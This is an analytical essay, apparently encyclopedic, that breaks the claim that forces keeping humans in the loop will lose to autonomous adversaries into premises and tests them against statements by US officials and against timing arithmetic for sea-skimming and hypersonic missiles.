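# The argument that forces with a human in the loop will lose to autonomous adversaries

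## What is the argument, and what does "human in the loop" mean?

Some US commanders, officials and members of government commissions argue that an armed force that waits for a person to approve each use of a weapon will lose to a force that lets its machines decide. They say that hypersonic weapons (missiles that fly above five times the speed of sound and manoeuvre within the atmosphere) and swarms (drones that coordinate with each other) may leave defenders too little time for a person to approve every shot. They expect China to hand these decisions to computers, and conclude that the United States must do the same or lose, and should reject or loosen any rule that prevents it. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the US Air Force, is among those who have made this argument most bluntly.

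### A ship and a missile

Suppose a warship's radar detects an incoming anti-ship missile, and the ship has a gun that a computer can aim and fire. With a human in the loop, the computer tracks the missile and aims the gun, but the gun fires only after an officer approves. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself once the missile's track meets conditions that people set beforehand, while an officer watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the gun also fires by itself, but nobody can intervene in time, perhaps because nobody is at the console or the engagement is over before a person could react.

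Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, draw much the same distinctions. In their account, a person in the loop may approve a specific group of targets as well as a single one, so the ship's officer could approve fire on a salvo of four missiles with one decision. They also say that engagements of this kind are so short that an officer who is supervising the gun may be unable to prevent a mistaken one and may only be able to stop the gun from making another.

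That blurs the border between "on" and "out of" the loop. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference as one of degree. It classes the Phalanx, the US Navy's automatic gun for close defence, as out of the loop because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. Scharre and Horowitz class comparable defences, such as the Navy's Aegis system, as on the loop because a crew member can still shut them down. The disagreement is over how late a
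 veto can come and still count as one.

In this scheme, being "in the loop" means choosing the target. The attacker's missile therefore has a human in the loop if a person aimed it at this particular ship, even though nobody can recall it after launch. In the 1980s, however, the US Navy had an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk missile that could fly to an area and search for a target there. Whoever launched it did not know which ship it would hit, so Scharre and Horowitz class such weapons as out of the loop.

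The term "autonomous weapon" also causes confusion. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the US definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises, so a ship's gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even when an officer is supervising it. People who contrast "human in the loop" with "autonomous" are therefore classing the supervised gun as autonomous, and much apparent disagreement comes from speakers who haven't noticed this.

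A military can also move weapons like the Phalanx and the Altius from one category to another by changing an order. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) describes how a sailor normally controls the Phalanx directly and switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

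### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. In rough outline, the ship's radar detects something, and the computer works out its course and speed, identifies it as hostile, and ranks it against other threats. A person or a machine then decides to fire. The ship fires a gun or interceptor, and the radar shows whether the missile is still coming. Machines already do most of this on a modern ship, and human approval is one step among many.

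A little arithmetic makes "too fast for a human" precise. Let *T* be the time between detection and impact, *m* the time the machines need to track, identify and aim, *f* the flight time of the defending shot, and *h* the time the officer takes to approve. Approval is possible only if

*m* + *h* + *f* ≤ *T*.

*T* is shorter when the incoming missile is faster or stays hidden for longer. A radar that sees further makes *T* longer without removing anybody from the decision. If the officer approves each of *k* missiles in turn, the approvals take *k* × *h*, whereas a single approval for the whole salvo takes *h*. An engagement is too fast for human approval when *h* is larger than the time left in *T* after *m* and *f*. Whether this happens depends on the particular weapon, sensor and procedure, not just the speed of the missile.

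The officer's decision also depends on information from machines. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see, relying on radar data and on signals that distinguish friend from foe. The pilot is still in the loop. Human approval guarantees that a person chose the target, but not that the person knew much about it.

### Boyd's loop, and what the short version leaves out

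The idea that the faster side wins is usually associated with John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who flew in the Korean War. Boyd described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, called the OODA loop. According to Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, it began as an insight about dogfights, where the pilot who completed the cycle faster had a decisive edge, and Boyd spent the next two decades expanding it into a general theory of conflict. A note in the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, which Kratman reproduces in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, states that the side that consistently completes the cycle faster gains an advantage that grows with every cycle, until events overtake the other side.

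This reasoning leads easily to removing people from the loop. White (2026), of the US Army War College, interprets Boyd's logic as running one's own loop faster than the adversary's, and observes that at extreme speeds the "decide" step becomes the bottleneck. The person then sets in advance the conditions under which the machine will act, instead of deciding whether to act.

Boyd valued speed, and his briefing *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026), which two former colleagues edited from a 1987 text, recommends getting inside the adversary's loop and compressing one's own time. But he called orientation the most important part of the loop. Orientation is the picture of the world that a person or staff builds from heritage, culture, past experience and current events, and it shapes what they notice and how they decide and act. Boyd argued that speed without harmony and initiative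 leads to confusion and finally to chaos. The briefing opens by criticizing commanders who respond to each failure with more sensors and better computers.

So the "faster wins" reading is more incomplete than wrong. TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) explains that a side may react very fast and still be constantly surprised because it has learned nothing about its opponent. One reader made a similar point about software in a reply to White, arguing that a computer that fuses many sensors into one picture improves observation but may bypass orientation altogether.

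How much this weakens the argument depends on the case. The ship's gun has little orienting to do in the last seconds before impact, because people did most of it when they wrote the firing conditions. Boyd's account of how faster cycles win, by filling opponents' minds with doubt and confusion, also doesn't apply to a missile, which has no mind. The case for an automatic gun rests on the arithmetic above and does not need Boyd. Arguments about a whole fleet or war do rely on his authority, and anyone making them most needs to account for orientation.

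### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and conclusions, the argument goes:

1. Some engagements will be too fast for a person to approve.
2. The delay that approval causes decides who wins.
3. The adversary will remove its own people from the decision.
4. So a force that keeps humans in the loop will lose.
5. So governments should refuse or loosen rules that require human control.

Step 4 depends on all three premises before it. Without premise 1, the officer always has time to approve, so requiring approval causes no significant disadvantage. Premise 1 alone implies only that the force will lose some engagements, and a fleet can lose a ship and still win the battle, for instance because it has more missiles or sees further. The argument relies on premise 2 to get from losing engagements to losing the war, and premise 2 is a much larger claim than it looks.

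The argument needs premise 3 because whether a force loses also depends on its opponent. If both sides keep people in the loop, both bear the delay, and one of them still wins. A missile flies just as fast when a person orders its launch, so the ship's crew could be too late even against an enemy who approves every shot by hand. That is a good reason to give the ship an automatic gun, but it does not establish step 4, which compares two forces. Step 4 also concerns a force that requires human approval for every use of weapons. If a navy lets its guns fire automatically at missiles but requires an officer's approval before it strikes a harbour, the conclusion applies to it only if the delay in the harbour strike is also decisive.

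Step 5 also requires that the rules in question demand human approval of every shot. Most of the wording in use is looser. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote it in 2023, stresses that it does not contain the words "human in the loop". States discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations agreed in 2019 that "human responsibility" for decisions to use force must remain (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). The UN's expert group has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026, *Meaningful Human Command*). An officer who switches the ship's gun to automatic, knowing what it will fire at, could plausibly satisfy any of these standards.

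Other formulas are harder to classify. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill so that humans retain authority over lethal force. "Authority" might mean approval of each shot or only the order that sends the weapon out, though "ultimate" suggests the order. Horowitz explains that US officials oppose the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners for a ban favour, because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. The United States does use the disputed words in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promises a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Few rules for conventional weapons come close to that, so a person could accept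 step 4 in full and still find no rule for step 5 to apply to.

Each part of the argument depends on a different question. What its advocates have claimed determines how strong a version of step 4 needs defending. How much time a defender has tests premise 1. The existing use of automatic defences tests step 5's assumption that rules stand in the way. Chinese military writing tests premise 3, and trials and wars test premise 2. Whether people can keep control without approving each shot tests the extra premise behind step 5. A war in which both sides fight at machine speed, too fast for a person to approve each step, tests whether removing people would spare a force the defeat in step 4.

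### Speed, jamming and the shortage of operators

Militaries want autonomy for several reasons, and people who defend the argument often don't distinguish between them. Scharre and Horowitz list faster reaction, lower demand for personnel, and the ability to keep working when communications fail as separate benefits, and only the first concerns machine speed.

Jamming is the reason most visible in Ukraine. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz tells Schneider that Russian electronic warfare kept cutting the radio link between Ukrainian pilots and their attack drones, and that some Ukrainian weapons can now finish the last kilometre by themselves. The pilots are quick enough but lack a connection, which Ukrainian forces have also tried to supply by trailing kilometres of fibre-optic cable behind the drone. This kind of autonomy can still leave a person in the loop. In Operation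 Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security, and the drones could carry on after losing the signal.

A shortage of operators is a separate problem. One person can fly one drone with care, but not fifty. Hepworth and colleagues describe a growing ratio of robots to people as a pressure towards more autonomy, and propose that people shift from controlling each machine to commanding many. There are too many decisions for the people available, even though no single decision has to be fast. A military could also respond by training more operators or by letting one approval cover a group.

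The reasons overlap in a saturation attack, where more weapons arrive together than the defence can handle one by one. If twenty missiles reach the ship within the same minute, their number creates a shortage of time, because approvals queue up while the missiles keep coming. This case therefore belongs to the machine-speed argument. A drone that completes its attack after losing its link belongs there only if a pilot with a working link would also have been too slow.

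## Who says so, and what exactly do they claim?

People who make this argument claim different things. Some claim only that soldiers need help from computers to keep up. Others want a person to supervise a weapon instead of approving each shot. A few hold that any human intervention loses the fight. This goes further than step 4 because it rules out human vetoes as well as human approvals.

### From cyber defence to "hyperwar"

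In 2016 the Pentagon's public position was close to the opposite. That March, Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, told a Washington Post event that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine. He made an exception for things that happen faster than humans can react, giving cyber and electronic warfare as examples (Daily Herald). He also thought authoritarian regimes might like autonomous weapons better, because such weapons leave the power to act with a few leaders. The columnist David Ignatius asked how the United States would counter an enemy willing to give robots lethal authority. According to Breaking Defense (2016), Work sidestepped the question and talked about ways for computers to assist human operators.

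The following year John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain gave a much bolder answer in "On Hyperwar", an essay in the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute (2017). Husain had a commercial interest in the subject because he ran the AI company SparkCognition (C4ISRNET, 2017). They defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. People set broad aims, and machines make thousands of their own decisions as they plan, carry out and adapt the mission. Allen and Husain predicted that the "decisive edge" would go to the side whose machines make and act on more decisions at once. They applied this to attack as well as defence, and described swarms striking an enemy throughout the depth of its forces.

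They illustrate the argument with two invented sea battles. In the first, a swarm cripples a US destroyer whose crew can't react in the few seconds available, and the captain orders them to abandon ship. In the second, set in 2027, a destroyer with automated cyber defences and a battery of autonomous interceptors survives a similar attack, though three hits kill and wound some of the crew.

The two stories differ in more than the human's role. A cyber attack had compromised the first ship's sensors and locked its crew out of their defences, so an automatic gun on that ship might have failed too. On the second ship, people still decide to open fire, but each decision covers many targets. The captain starts the interceptor battery, and the weapons officer releases the close-in guns. Allen and Husain have the captain reflect afterwards that human decisions nearly lost the ship at almost every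 point. But they invented the battle, so it can illustrate their claim but not prove it.

By September 2019 Work had left office and was more willing to delegate to machines. In an interview excerpted in HotAir's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019), he asked of war at machine speed, "at what point is the human an impediment?" and answered that people can't keep up and must delegate. He had extended his 2016 exception for cyber and electronic warfare to fighting at machine speed in general. Yet a month earlier, according to Breaking Defense (2019), he had told an audience that he worried less about robot weapons than about a computer that analyses intelligence and orders people to fire, above all to fire nuclear missiles; the people obeying it would formally be in the loop.

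### The Commission and the hundred drones

Work was also vice-chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on the technology. In its final report, in March 2021, the Commission warned against trying to defend without AI against adversaries who operate at machine speed. This warning is about lacking AI, so a navy could heed it by giving its officers better software while still requiring them to approve each shot.

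The Commission also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, and Work defended that position more on grounds of accuracy than speed. He expected such weapons to misidentify fewer targets than people do, and so to cause fewer casualties. HotAir's *U.S. has "moral imperative" to develop AI weapons, says panel* (2021) quotes him calling it a moral imperative "to at least pursue this hypothesis". His use of "hypothesis" was more cautious than the language of many later speakers.

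General Mike Murray described the problem most concretely, at a conference on the law of war on 22 April 2021. He led Army Futures Command, which plans how the US Army will fight and what it will buy. He imagined a hundred drones flying low and jamming American sensors until the last moment, and asked whether a person could rank them and then make a hundred separate engagement decisions. He then asked whether a human in the loop was "even necessary" when the target is a machine. Unlike the first question, which is about speed, this one would arise even if the drones were slow, because nobody is aboard them.

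Murray accepted automatic fire at drones and missiles, which he said the Army already had, but insisted that a person be involved in any decision to kill another human. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* describes this requirement as official Pentagon policy, but it is stricter than the wording of Directive 3000.09. He spoke of "nuanced cases" in which people can't keep up, as Inside Defense reported, not of war as a whole. The Association of the United States Army's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority* adds that he regarded the Army as bound by the policy of elected lawmakers and called for a debate.

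Murray also gave an example that is evidence against the stronger claims. In the Army's Project Convergence exercises in 2020, AI found possible targets in satellite images and passed them to artillery batteries in tens of seconds, compared with tens of minutes for the traditional process. The Army saved most of that time even though a person approved every order before it reached the guns.

Work made a milder claim in November 2021. He described younger officers with AI outperforming more experienced ones, and predicted a "decisive advantage" for the side with the best algorithms. He also thought China was ahead in some areas, such as access to data. Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) reported these views but questioned whether commanders who stay in the loop would feel free to reject a computer's advice when the war moves at the computer's pace.

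### "If the human is in the loop, you will lose"

Kendall made his remark on 2 December 2023, while Secretary of the Air Force, at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting of officials, officers and defence executives. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* gives the passage in full. He argued that time is the critical factor on the battlefield, and that AI will do more complicated things than people can, faster and more accurately. He said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." He allowed that people could supervise and watch the AI, "but if you try to intervene you are going to lose." His reason was that a person takes longer than the AI.

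Kendall rejects a human in the loop and appears to accept one on the loop, but expects any supervisor who uses the veto to lose.

Delay is a good reason to drop approval but a poor one to forbid intervention. Approval takes time on every shot. A veto takes none until somebody uses it, because the weapon carries on firing while the supervisor watches. Whether to use it depends on who is more likely to be right. Suppose a supervisor who intervenes is right with probability *p* and prevents a harm *H*, but is otherwise wrong and causes a harm *C* by stopping a shot that was needed. On average, intervening pays if

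*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Kendall's last sentence in effect says that this never holds. With a missile seconds from the ship, *C* may be the ship, and a supervisor acting on a hunch should probably leave the gun alone. If the gun is tracking a friendly airliner that the supervisor can identify, *p* is close to one and *H* is everyone on board. Kendall can rule out intervention in general only if the machines are more accurate than their supervisors in nearly every case, including when the supervisor has noticed something wrong.

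On the same panel, he acknowledged that AI could make two mistakes with lethal force: failing to engage a target it should have engaged, and attacking civilians, US forces or allies. Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* also reports that he considered AI nowhere near general human intelligence and wanted people held responsible for what it does. He dismissed the idea of a rogue robot shooting everything in sight.

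Those comments suggest a more coherent position, in which people would test the weapon and set its rules before a fight, leave it alone during the fight, and answer for the results afterwards. This is a serious proposal, but it would be strange to punish an operator who watched a weapon attack the wrong target after learning in training that intervening means losing. Responsibility would have to fall on whoever tested the weapon or sent it out, and Kendall left open who that should be.

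He also didn't specify whether "you" would lose a dogfight, a battle or a war. The time difference he cited bears most directly on the dogfight, and he gave no separate reason for premise 2.

By July 2026 Kendall, now out of office, was basing the argument on accuracy. At a roundtable of the Mitchell Institute, which studies air power, he proposed that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, commanders should "let the AI do it". He added, "But you got to be confident of that." Military Times reports that he called for testing, for training the people who work with AI, and for simulations that show whether their interventions were necessary. Such simulations would be unnecessary if every intervention led to defeat. This later version of his argument is easier to defend, but it is broader in one respect, because deciding whom to kill plainly includes attack.

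Kendall's examples support his claim unevenly. He had flown in an F-16 under AI control and judged it at least as good as the best pilots at the manoeuvres it was flying, but handling an aircraft is a different skill from choosing a target. He could easily imagine AI being perfect on a shooting range where targets pop up, but a range is designed so that the right answer is known. He added that AI is never tired or afraid. He also said many Americans would rather have a robot stop them in traffic than a police officer, because its makers can program it not to shoot, but that is an advantage in restraint rather than speed.

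### Ninety seconds and a contract

Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and an under secretary in what the administration calls the Department of War. In early March 2026 he was publicly explaining why contract talks with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had broken down. Anthropic wanted to exclude the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had just designated the company a supply chain risk, which cut off its defence work.

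Michael's main example was a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. He argued that a person might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, and that an automatic response in space carries little risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you." He was referring to Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield with interceptors in orbit. He also described a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers on a base sleep. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports both scenarios. Murray would not have objected to either, because both are purely defensive and the targets are machines.

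Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic's negotiators granted an exception for the drone swarm and were open to one for the missiles, but wanted him to call whenever he needed another. Anthropic called that characterization "patently false". Its stated objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's AI is not reliable enough for them.

Michael rejected working by exceptions and wanted terms that allowed all lawful use, because he couldn't predict every way the military might use AI over the next 20 years. A buyer may understandably want flexibility, but that is a different reason from the 90 seconds. The missile example justifies an exception for missile defence. The terms Michael sought would also cover a drone that hunts for people to attack, if the law permits it, and neither of his examples shows that such a drone must operate without human approval. He also said that the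 military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk, which is a weaker position than a general rule that humans should be out of the loop.

### Three claims of different strength

The table sorts the statements by how much control each speaker would take from the human operator. "Help" means people need AI to keep up but can still make the decision. "No approval" means the weapon may fire without a person approving each shot. "No intervention" means a force will lose even if a person's only role is to stop the weapon.

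| Speaker | Position at the time | Claim | Defence or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Husain, 2017 | Retired general and AI executive | Close to no intervention | Both |
| Work, September 2019 | Former deputy secretary | No approval | Unspecified |
| The Commission, 2021 | Advisory body to government | Help | Defence |
| Murray, April 2021 | Serving general | No approval, if the target is a machine | Defence |
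| Work, November 2021 | Former deputy secretary | Help | Unspecified |
| Kendall, December 2023 | Serving civilian head of the Air Force | No intervention | The battlefield in general |
| Michael, March 2026 | Serving under secretary | No approval | Defence in the examples, any lawful use in the contract |
| Kendall, July 2026 | Former secretary | No approval, once AI is better | Includes attack |

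The strongest claim in the table comes from a civilian secretary and from a retired general writing with the head of an AI company. No serving officer in the table makes it. This doesn't mean the claim is false, but "commanders say" describes its sources poorly.

Speakers also differ in how they describe the opponent. Kendall, Michael and Work (in 2021) name China, whereas Murray spoke of "a future opponent" and Allen and Husain of "near-peer opponents". Kendall said in 2023 that China uses AI aggressively and that the American lead is shrinking. That falls short of premise 3, because a military can use a great deal of AI and still have officers choose the targets. Michael came closer in December 2025, when he told another Reagan forum that the adversary has "no rules on this, none", but he was talking about AI agents that break into computer networks. Chinese evidence is needed to establish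 what the PLA, China's armed forces, intends for its weapons.

Some of the officers closest to the problem don't go nearly as far as Kendall. Admiral Samuel Paparo commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific and would lead them in a war with China. On the panel with Michael, recorded in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025), he said that the more defensive the task, the more commanders should rely on machines, but "Don't lose human agency over the offensive operations." He also complained that potential adversaries have no guardrails and argued that the United States must accept more legal risk to reduce the physical risk to its troops, but he doesn't conclude that people should give up decisions to attack.

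General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, spoke at the same forum as Kendall in 2023. He agreed that speed was changing war but expected the future to be "about human-machine teaming", with algorithms sorting the data so that human analysts could make the decision. A month earlier, Schuyler Moore, the civilian chief technology officer of US Central Command, had said that AI performed unevenly and that in a conflict officials would more often than not put it aside or use it only where they were very sure of the risks.

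### What reached policy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with the heading "Speed Wins" (Department of War, 2026). He applied the phrase to how fast the department learns and adopts new software. He ordered monthly reports on deployment speed and wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The unclassified text doesn't make Kendall's argument, because it contains nothing about whether a person must approve a shot. When Hegseth presented the strategy at SpaceX that month, he contrasted speed with committee cycles "measured in months and years" (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*).

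Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. In AI research, it means getting a system to do what people intend. If he meant it in that sense, he was accepting less reliable AI for the sake of speed. But he may have meant only that not every office would have agreed, since in the speech the line comes just after his complaint about committees.

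Two other parts of the strategy bear more directly on human control. One project, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". This could bring software close to the decision to fire, but it does not settle who makes that decision. Hegseth also ordered that the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. That clause prevents suppliers from forbidding autonomous weapons, but it does not require anyone to build them or to take an officer out of a decision. It was the central demand in the dispute with Anthropic.

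Hegseth's stated reason for the Autonomous Warfare Command was that the Pentagon's way of buying equipment can't keep pace with technology on the battlefield (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*), although the command sounds like the argument put into practice. He announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star headquarters with powers like those of a military service, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the lesson he drew from Ukraine, the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", and his plan to join procurement to operations. He wanted to cut the delay of months or years between an engineer and a front-line unit.

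The other reason is money. The officials setting up the command wrote on 30 November that its approved mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. If Congress passes no law, the secretary can delegate existing powers to the command. Hegseth named the preparatory project after Agincourt, where English longbows beat costlier French armour in 1415, though Vincent points out that France won the war. A command with thousands of cheap drones may well want them to choose their own targets, but it will first face a shortage of people to fly them.

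## How much time does a defender have?

Premise 1 of the argument is that some engagements will be too fast for a person to approve. We can test this with arithmetic, because the time available depends mainly on how far away the defender detects a weapon and how fast the weapon flies.

### A missile just above the sea

A ship's radar can't detect a missile that is still below the horizon. From a height *h* above a globe of radius *R*, the horizon is about √(2*Rh*) away. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. With heights in metres, a radar at height *h*₁ can first detect a missile at height *h*₂ when the distance between them, in kilometres, is

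*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂).

If the radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres, *d* is about 27.6 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, it takes 28 seconds.

The officer gets only part of this time. Suppose the computers need 10 seconds to track the missile, identify it and aim, the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, and it must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away so that wreckage doesn't reach the ship.

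| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to impact | 92 s | 28 s |
| Missile's last 5 km | −17 s | −5 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −5 s | −5 s |
| Tracking, identifying, aiming | −10 s | −10 s |
| Left for a person | 60 s | 8 s |

The deductions are illustrative, and the result for the faster missile depends heavily on them. If the computers took 20 seconds instead of 10, an officer facing the slower missile would still have 50 seconds, but even a fully automatic ship would fire two seconds too late against the faster one.

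Against the slower missile, an officer who takes 15 seconds to approve a launch still has time to see the first interceptor miss and fire another. The ship has no time for a second attempt against the faster missile, even without the approval step. An interceptor launched as soon as the computers are ready meets that missile about 9 kilometres out, when it is too late to launch another, so the ship would have to fire two at once.

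A higher radar gives any defender more time. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* gives 31.8 kilometres as the range at which an antenna at 30 metres can detect the same missile. That adds 14 seconds against the slower missile and 4 against the faster. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres has a horizon of about 400 kilometres, so a defender would have more than six minutes even against the faster missile, provided the radar can pick out such a small object against the sea. Some layers of warm air bend radar waves further and extend the horizon, while other weather conditions shorten it.

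### Nine to fifteen seconds in the Red Sea

In early 2024, *60 Minutes* interviewed US Navy officers who were defending shipping against the Houthis, a militia in Yemen. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper estimates that a destroyer captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down an anti-ship ballistic missile. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the USS *Mason*, gives the same figure and says he can see these missiles when they are one to two minutes away. By the time of the interviews, the *Mason* and three other warships had shot down more than a dozen of them.

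Cooper put the missile's speed at about 3,000 miles an hour, or 1.3 kilometres per second, so it travels roughly 80 to 160 kilometres in one to two minutes. It is faster than either sea-skimmer in the table, but the crew detects it much earlier because it comes down from high above the horizon.

Cooper and Smith were describing the time available and had not timed their crews. Successful interceptions also don't show how often a captain nearly ran out of time. Still, the interceptions are good evidence that a trained person can make this decision in seconds. A captain who recognizes the signs of an attack can also do some of the preparation before the launch. Rear Admiral Mark Miguez, who commanded the carrier group, said that his crews would detect a Houthi reconnaissance drone and that an attack would follow five or ten minutes later.

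The faster sea-skimmer leaves 8 seconds, just below the captains' range, so premise 1 is plausible there. It is even more plausible at close range. The same broadcast described a destroyer that used its last-resort gun against a cruise missile a mile away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in about five seconds, and the gun needs part of that time to hit it.

### Hypersonic missiles are fast, but also low

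A boost-glide weapon, the main type of long-range hypersonic missile, launches on a rocket much like a ballistic missile's. After the rocket burns out, the glider coasts above the atmosphere, re-enters it and pulls up. It then glides tens of kilometres above the ground until it dives at its target.

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) compared a hypersonic glider with a ballistic warhead of the same weight on the same rocket. It based the glider on the HTV-2, an American experimental vehicle, and took the lift-to-drag ratio from Acton's analysis of the HTV-2's test flights in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (2015). The ballistic warhead could follow either a high arc, which needs the least energy, or a flatter path called a depressed trajectory.

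The glider reached its target later than the warhead on the flatter path and somewhat sooner than the one on the high arc. Over distances of 6,000 to 8,500 kilometres, all of them took between 15 and 35 minutes. On a flight of 8,100 kilometres, the glide begins about 10 minutes after launch, at 6.1 kilometres per second, and Tracy and Wright's equations imply roughly 16 more minutes to the target. The glider has the shorter route, but drag halves its speed over 6,000 kilometres of gliding. An attacker would therefore save a few minutes by switching from the high arc to gliders, but would save more by using the flatter ballistic path.

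Low flight has a much larger effect on warning from ground radar. By the horizon formula, a radar could detect a glider at an altitude of 40 kilometres from about 840 kilometres away, which leaves three and a half minutes at 4 kilometres per second. Tracy and Wright put the detection range at only a few hundred kilometres. A warhead on the high arc climbs above 1,000 kilometres, so a sufficiently powerful radar near the target could detect it more than ten minutes before impact, even though it arrives faster than the glider.

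Satellites recover much of the lost time because they detect the rocket's heat at launch. Researchers have disagreed about whether satellites can then track the glider by its own heat. Tracy and Wright calculated that both older and newer US warning satellites could do so for most of the glide. Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, found two errors in that calculation. It assumed an angle to the airflow at which the glider could not have stayed in level flight, and it used a heating formula that gave temperatures that were too high.

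With those errors corrected, the glider was far dimmer. Candler and Leyva calculated that at 6 kilometres per second, its brightness in the wavelengths that the newer satellites use was 22 kilowatts per steradian (a measure of brightness in one direction), down from the earlier figure of 370. The older satellites would miss the glider, but the newer ones would still detect it because their estimated threshold is about 6 kilowatts per steradian.

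Tracy and Wright (2023), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, accepted the better aerodynamic data but pointed to another simulation of the same glider, in which emission was several times higher under similar conditions. Nobody has fully explained the difference. Both sides agree that the newer satellites can detect a fast glider, but detection is least certain as the glider slows towards five times the speed of sound.

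In the 2021 model, a glider that had become too dim for the newer satellites to detect could still fly another 400 kilometres onwards or turn up to 200 kilometres to one side. Candler and Leyva's lower figures imply that it would fade from view sooner. A base commander might therefore know for twenty minutes that a missile was coming, but learn only in the last few that it was heading for that base. An interceptor also needs a precise track of the glider, not just its rough position.

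Critics of the modelling objected to its scope. Defense News' *In support of US hypersonic system development* (2021) points out that long-range gliders are only some of the hypersonic weapons the Pentagon is developing. Critics in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step* (2021) argue that newer designs perform very differently from the HTV-2. The objection about range matters more here, because a missile averaging 2 kilometres per second covers 1,000 kilometres in a little over eight minutes. A ship or base in the western Pacific could have much less warning than a city in the United States, though still minutes, counted from launch.

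### What Michael's 90 seconds could mean

All of these flights last longer than the 90 seconds in Michael's example. SecurityWeek summarized the scenario as 90 seconds to respond to the missile, but in the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), Michael said "90 seconds before it separates". He then mentioned decoys and wanting to hit the missile from space, so he was apparently describing the boost phase, when the payload is still attached to its rocket. At that point, a missile fired from China at the continental United States would be about twenty minutes from impact.

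Ninety seconds is a plausible figure for the boost phase. Large solid-fuelled rockets typically burn for about three minutes, and satellites need part of that time to detect the launch and establish a track. The older warning satellites scan the Earth every 10 seconds, while Tracy and Wright assume that the newer type scans it every second. The mention of decoys fits a ballistic missile better than a glider, because air slows a light decoy much more than a heavy warhead.

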